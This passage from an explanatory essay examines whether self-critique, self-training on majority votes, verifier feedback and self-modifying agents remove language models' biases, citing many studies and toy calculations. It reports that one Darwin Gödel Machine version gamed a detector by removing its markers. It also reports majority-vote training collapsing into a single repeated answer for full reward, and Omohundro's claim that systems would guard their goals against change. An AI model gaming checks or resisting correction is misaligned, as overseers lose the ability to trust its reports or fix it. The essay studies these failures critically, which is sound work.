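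Revision can also make a proof worse. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) found that proofs' scores both rose and fell during refinement. But with repeated checking and revision, a model can solve many problems that it doesn't solve in the first round. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), a Nemotron model had no accepted proof for 51 olympiad problems after one round. After ten more rounds of refinement guided by a verifier's comments, it had accepted proofs for 44 of them.

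#### What outside feedback adds

A perfect verifier flags every wrong answer and no right ones, so b falls to zero and the model only has to find the correction. A model with 95% accuracy and a c of 0.3 would then rise to 96.5%. This gain doesn't depend on meeting the threshold for unaided critique.

Huang and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4 comes close to comparing the two kinds of feedback directly. GPT-4 reached 97.5% accuracy with the answer key, compared with 89.0% after two unaided reviews. It also used less computation with the key, because the process stopped whenever its answer was right. An answer key is unrealistic as feedback, but a proof checker or software tests can sometimes replace it.

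*VERITAS* (2026) compares methods for writing proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Five independent attempts per theorem solved 175 of 244 theorems (71.7%). A method that kept working with the checker on the other 69 solved 34 more, for a total of 85.7%, but some of that gain might have come from the additional attempts it made.

*ReAPO* (2026) compares independent attempts at competition problems with an equal number of attempts made in pairs, where the model learns from a verifier whether its first attempt failed before making the second. Independent attempts worked slightly better when there were very few, but with more attempts, the pairs matched the success rate of 2,048 independent attempts using roughly 1,200 responses. Knowing about a failure therefore made the next attempt more useful, at least for this small model.

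Outside feedback can mislead a model when the verifier is wrong. *ExeCRE* (2026) describes a programming problem on which a model's first solution was correct, but a faulty test generated by another program reported an error. Feedback like this raises b because it encourages the model to change working code. If the same model writes both the solution and its tests, both can contain the same misreading of the problem, and the wrong solution will then pass.

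## Whether models that train or modify themselves lose their biases

Self-critique changes one answer, but the model still has the same weights and the same biases when it answers the next question. If a system could change itself, a correction would carry over to every later answer. Long before today's language models, some writers argued that a system with this ability would use it to become rational.

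### The argument from self-modification

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless someone counteracts them. These include drives to improve themselves and to act more like the rational agent of economic theory, which maximises expected utility. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, made related arguments about systems that could read and improve their own source code.

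In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a talk about the paper, Omohundro illustrates the harm of irrationality with circular preferences, which in theory let other people drain someone's money. Competition and natural selection create pressure against irrational behaviour only when someone is exploiting it, but a system that can examine its own design could look for every weakness in advance. Omohundro expects such a system to have an incentive to "eliminate all irrationalities in itself", as long as this doesn't use too many resources.

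The argument needs four premises:

1. The system can represent the right norm.
2. It can detect where it departs from that norm.
3. Its goals give it a reason to remove those departures.
4. The changes it makes do what it intended.

Expected utility theory is a norm of consistency, and a consistent agent can still be wrong. An agent that overestimates every weight by 30% need not have circular preferences that others could exploit. It would still overpay for anything whose value depends on weight, and it would need information about real weights to discover the error. For problems like the cab problem, where people dispute the norm itself, the system would first have to settle that dispute.

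A self-modifying system's clearest advantage over people is in detecting its own biases. Students in an anchoring experiment can't notice the effect because they see only one anchor. A program could run copies of itself on thousands of paired prompts and compare the answers. But it would still have to think of the right pairs, and the comparison would miss any error that affected both answers equally.

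Omohundro also argues that the system would protect its goals from change, because a successor with different goals would no longer pursue the present ones. This is a problem for the third premise when the bias is part of the goal. If a faulty training objective has given a model a preference for high estimates, the model would use that preference to judge which changes are improvements.

The fourth premise has a similar problem, because a biased judge may approve a biased successor. Suppose a system's estimates of some objects' weights average 130 when the true average is 100, and it has to choose between two successors whose estimates average 100 and 125. If it compares them with its own estimates, the accurate successor seems to be off by 30 and the biased one by only 5, so it would choose the biased one. If it could weigh the objects, it would choose correctly.

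Self-modification could still remove a bias, but these objections show that whether it does depends on what the system uses to judge the result. Omohundro imagined systems that would understand themselves in detail before making changes. Nobody can yet understand a language model's weights in that much detail, so most experiments use self-training, in which the model's own outputs become its training data.

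### A toy model of self-training

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model gives the right one with probability p. The model answers twice, independently, and keeps the answer only if both attempts agree. It then trains until its answers have the same proportions as the ones it kept. Both attempts are right with probability p² and both are wrong with probability (1 − p)², so the new probability of a right answer is

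p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

If p starts at 0.6, it rises to 0.69 after one round and 0.84 after two. If it starts at 0.4, it falls to 0.31 and then 0.17. Each round squares the odds, so whichever answer was more common soon becomes almost certain.

Suppose a test has 100 such questions. The model starts with p = 0.6 on 70 of them and p = 0.4 on the other 30. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the error rate on each question splits into a systematic part, (1 − p)², and a random part, p(1 − p). The table shows the averages over all 100 questions.

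| Rounds of self-training | Accuracy | Systematic error | Random error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 54% | 22% | 24% |
| 1 | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| 2 | 63% | 23% | 14% |
| Many | 70% | 30% | 0% |

Accuracy rises by 16 percentage points, but systematic error also increases. A majority vote over many attempts by the original model would have reached the same accuracy without any training. Self-training teaches the model to give the majority answer in a single attempt, but it now gets the same 30 questions wrong every time.

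*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a more general version of the last row. If training rewards whichever answer the model gives most often, it drives the probability of that answer to 1, whether or not it is right.

### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, use the word "sharpening" for any training that moves a model towards the responses it is already most certain of. In one version, the reward for a response is the logarithm of the probability that the original model gave it, and β again sets the penalty for departing from that model. At the optimum, each response has a probability proportional to

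(original probability)^(1 + 1/β)

When β is 1, the exponent is 2, which for two possible responses gives exactly the formula in the toy model. As β approaches zero, the probability of the most likely response approaches 1.

Self-training of this kind can't create information that the model lacks, as Huang and colleagues point out, but it can make existing information easier to use. Calculating the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most probable complete response can be extremely hard because a response consists of many tokens. A model that picks the likeliest token at each step may miss it. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, sampling 50 responses and keeping the one to which the model assigned the highest probability often gave better accuracy than picking token by token.

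*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) studies several ways of rewarding a model with signals from the model itself and concludes that they all sharpen its initial preferences. This helps when the model's confidence matches its correctness, so that its most probable responses tend to be right. Otherwise, the same process "systematically reinforces errors".

### The gap between generating and verifying

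A model can also judge its answers by examining each one instead of counting how often each occurs. Suppose it accepts right answers with probability r and wrong ones with probability w. Training on the accepted answers then multiplies the odds of a right answer by r/w. If p is 0.4, r is 0.8 and w is 0.4, the odds double and p rises to 0.57, even though the wrong answer was initially more common. If the model accepts wrong answers more often than right ones, so that r is 0.4 and w is 0.8, p falls to 0.25.

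In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define the generation-verification gap as the accuracy of the answers a model keeps minus the accuracy of all its answers. In the two examples, the gap is +17 and −15 percentage points. They measured it by having models from several families write 128 answers to each question and then judge them.

The gap depended heavily on the task. On trivia questions, it was below 1 percentage point for Qwen-2 models of every size, including one with 72 billion parameters that answered 41% correctly. A model that hasn't learned a fact has little basis for recognising the correct answer. On small sudoku puzzles, where anyone who knows the rules can check a solution, the same 72-billion-parameter model solved only 9%, but having it filter its own solutions raised this to 26%. Smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing, apparently because they couldn't check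 the solutions.

Scale therefore seems to help self-training indirectly. On mathematics problems, models with larger pre-training budgets had a larger relative gap (the improvement as a share of the remaining error) under some methods of judging answers. But Song and colleagues also found that a fixed judge became less useful as the model writing the answers improved, because the remaining errors were harder to spot.

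Repeating the process soon stopped helping. When Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters trained on their own approved answers to school mathematics problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. Larger models did not keep improving for longer. The 7-billion-parameter model's answers also became less varied. It became more likely to be right at least once in a few attempts, but less likely to be right at least once in many. Song and colleagues suggest that it couldn't verify rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones, as the toy model does when p starts below one half.

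#### Scores that rise without the work improving

A model's scores for its own work can rise without the work improving. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, had models translate sentences, score their own translations and revise them ten times, keeping a revision only if they scored it higher than the previous version. The models' weights did not change, but the selection works as it would in self-training. On a scale from −25 to 0, GPT-4 initially scored its translations from Yoruba 8.1 points higher than a human rater did, and 14.6 points higher after ten rounds. Gemini's gap grew from 9.6 to 17.6 points. The human scores showed no measurable improvement.

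Part of this growth could occur even with an unbiased judge. Suppose the original translation and ten revisions are equally good, and the judge's scores have a random error with a standard deviation of 4. The highest of the 11 scores will be about 6 points too high on average, because choosing the highest score favors errors that raise the score. That is close to the increase for GPT-4. Selection doesn't explain the 8 points of inflation before any selection, which looks like a systematic preference for the model's own work. The human comparison is also small, since one graduate student rated 50 examples from each stage.

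### Training on majority answers

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) applied the voting idea to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics. The model generated 32 solutions to each problem, and reinforcement learning rewarded those that ended in the most common answer, without using the correct answers.

At its best, this training roughly doubled the model's accuracy on competition problems it had not trained on. With two of the three sets of training problems, it worked about as well as training on correct answers. With the third and hardest set, it reached 75% of the accuracy that training on correct answers eventually produced. Then, after about 400 to 600 training steps, accuracy collapsed. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

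The toy model doesn't predict a collapse this severe. Its training strengthens whichever answer was already more common, so if the majority answer was correct, it stays correct. In a real model, training can also change which answer is most common. Giving the same answer to every problem guarantees a unanimous vote and the maximum reward, and may be easier to learn than solving the problems. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a small Qwen model trained for 846 steps on majority answers correctly calculated that a solution required 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. All its other attempts also ended in 0, so it received full reward.

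Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to prevent or delay the collapse. One was to stop training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers, which is a form of external feedback. Another was to train on the original model's majority answers, which stay fixed throughout training. Training only on the easiest third of the problems also helped, even when they judged difficulty by how strongly the model's attempts agreed.

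### When wrong votes cancel out

Experiments from 2026 reveal a more basic limitation of the toy model. It treats each question separately, so training can only worsen the model's answers to a question when the majority answer is wrong. In a real network, all questions share the same weights. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) calculate that when a model trains on a batch of 64 or more questions, each question contributes less than 1% of the change in its own answer, and the other questions contribute the rest.

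A wrong vote on one question therefore does little damage unless the wrong votes on many questions push the weights in the same direction. To test this, Wilson and colleagues compared the direction in which different rewards would move a model's weights with the direction that the correct answers would move them. A score of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and a negative score means opposite. (Estimates can slightly exceed 1 because of sampling error.)

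| Source of the rewards | Responses with the wrong reward | Direction score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Correct answers, with random mistakes added | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Correct answers, with mistakes that favour short responses | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| The same, with more mistakes | 31.4% | −0.129 |

Random mistakes in a fifth of the rewards left the direction intact, but the same number of mistakes nearly destroyed it when they followed a rule that applied to every question. This is again the difference between random and systematic error, but across questions instead of across attempts. Training can still correct a wrong answer that the model gives to one question every time, if its errors on other questions have nothing in common with that one.

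Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on its own majority votes for 20 steps and tested it on 134 hard problems from outside the training run. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After training, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as they would expect from a new sample of votes. The majority answer changed from right to wrong on about 3 of the other 68.

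Their comparison with training on correct answers comes close to measuring the two kinds of error separately. A majority of 64 attempts removes most random error, so the mistakes that remain are mostly systematic. The table shows the improvement on 500 mathematics problems, in percentage points:

| Training | Accuracy of a single attempt | Accuracy of a majority of 64 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On its own majority votes | +23.7 | +2.6 |
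| On correct answers | +26.2 | +9.9 |

Training on the model's own majority votes improved single attempts nearly as much as training on the correct answers did, but it improved the majority answer only about a quarter as much. Self-training therefore removed a little systematic error, contrary to the toy model, but most of its benefit came from making single attempts agree with the vote.

These results warrant caution because the training runs were short and used one model, and because Qwen models sometimes improve even when rewards have nothing to do with correctness. Over the nine steps that Wilson and colleagues examined in detail, errors from the votes also accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

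The pattern in the toy model still appears on some problems, especially when a model trains repeatedly on the same few. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small mathematics model that learned to solve some competition problems this way but got worse at others. The paper attributes the decline to repeated rewards for wrong majority answers. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is named after this failure, in which the right answer disappears from the model's attempts.

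Self-training will probably correct cognitive biases less easily than mistakes in mathematics. Anchoring shifts estimates of pelicans' weights, marketing budgets and many other quantities in the same way, so it resembles the rewards that favoured short responses. Wilson and colleagues expect self-training to fail when errors recur across many questions, as with widespread misconceptions, but they did not train a model on such questions. A test could train a model on the estimates it votes for when given an anchor, then measure whether anchors shift its estimates more than before.

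### Agents that rewrite their own code

Some systems come closer to the self-modification that Omohundro described. The Darwin Gödel Machine, presented in 2025, is a coding agent that edits its own program, including the tools and procedures it uses for its tasks. It keeps earlier versions and tests each new one on programming problems. Its success rate rose from 20% to 50% on a test of fixing bugs in real software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on a test covering several programming languages.

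The language model inside the agent stayed the same, so any bias in its weights stayed too. New code could work around a bias, for example by running a prompt twice with different numbers in it, but only if the tests rewarded this, and programming tests mostly don't. When the researchers asked the agent to stop falsely reporting that it had used a tool, one version scored well by removing the markers their detector relied on, without solving the problem.

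### A verifier that does not share the error

Self-training works much better when the verifier can't make the same mistake as the model. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts two methods. One trains the model on the answer with the most votes, so a popular wrong answer gains votes each round. The other first checks answers with an outside tool, which can override the popular answer before the model trains on it.

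A proof checker is the strictest verifier of this kind. Recall the problem on which large models gave the same wrong answer almost every time: if John has a pet, then he has a dog, and he doesn't have a dog. Does it follow that he has no pet? A vote among attempts that mostly answer "no" would train the model to answer "no" even more often. In a language such as Lean, the model would have to support its answer with a proof. A proof that John has no pet takes three steps:

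1. Assume that John has a pet.
2. By the first statement, he has a dog.
3. This contradicts the second statement, so the assumption is false.

The checker accepts this because each step follows a rule of logic. To prove that the conclusion doesn't follow, the model would have to describe a case in which both statements are true and John has a pet, and no such case exists. The number of attempts that favour the wrong answer makes no difference.

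In the notation above, a perfect checker has w = 0, so a right answer needs to appear only once. If a model finds a valid proof in 1% of its attempts, 100 independent attempts will include at least one 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Training on that proof makes the model more likely to give an answer it rarely gave before, whereas a majority vote would have discarded that answer. In the VERITAS experiments, models proved more theorems with Lean's help, which shows that such a checker can lead models to proofs they miss in a few attempts.

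The proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes a given formal statement. If the model mistranslates the original question into that statement, a valid proof can answer the wrong question. Many cognitive biases also affect decisions with no provable answer, such as how much to spend on a marketing campaign.

### Changing the model's internal activity

Researchers can also modify a model to target a specific bias and measure the result, without relying on the model's own judgment. *CogBias*, published in April 2026, tests two ways of doing this. It groups biases into four families: judgment (such as anchoring), information processing (such as choosing by order of presentation), social bias, and response bias (such as favouring the first option in an opinion question).

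The simpler method adds an instruction to the prompt, for example to think carefully and rely only on objective facts. Without such an instruction, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B chose the first option in opinion questions about 78% of the time, compared with 37% by chance. Instructions improved the models' average score for ignoring position by 40.5 points out of 100. They raised accuracy by 5.9 points on the social questions but lowered it by 4.4 points on judgment biases, and they made little difference to information processing.

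The other method, activation steering, changes the numbers that pass through the network while it writes. The researchers recorded this internal activity for prompts that encouraged a mental shortcut and for similar prompts that warned against it. The average difference between the two gave a direction v for each family of biases. During later answers, they replaced the network's activity h with

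h − αv

where α sets the strength of the change. At the best settings for each family, this reduced the share of biased answers by 26% to 32% in Llama and Qwen.

The paper's own checks cast doubt on whether this is the targeted repair that the argument from self-modification calls for. The researchers repeated the experiment with random directions in place of v. For judgment biases in Qwen, the learned direction lowered the bias score by 0.120 and random directions lowered it by 0.123. In all eight combinations of model and bias family, the difference between learned and random directions was small enough to be due to chance. Steering may therefore have reduced measured bias mainly by disturbing the network. In a preliminary test, strong steering eliminated the measured bias, but accuracy on ten elementary questions, such as the capital of France, also fell to zero at strengths of 1.0 or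 more.

*CogBias* reports that Llama lost less than 1 percentage point on average across 25 tests of other abilities, but this was at a much weaker setting, which reduced bias by only 5% to 9%. Qwen lost an average of 19.0 points with the setting for judgment biases and 10.8 with the one for information processing, but only about 1 point or less with the other two. On one set of medical questions, it lost about 50 points.

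A system that modified itself and checked only its bias score could have accepted any of these changes as an improvement. The researchers saw the problems because they also tried random directions and tested abilities unrelated to bias.
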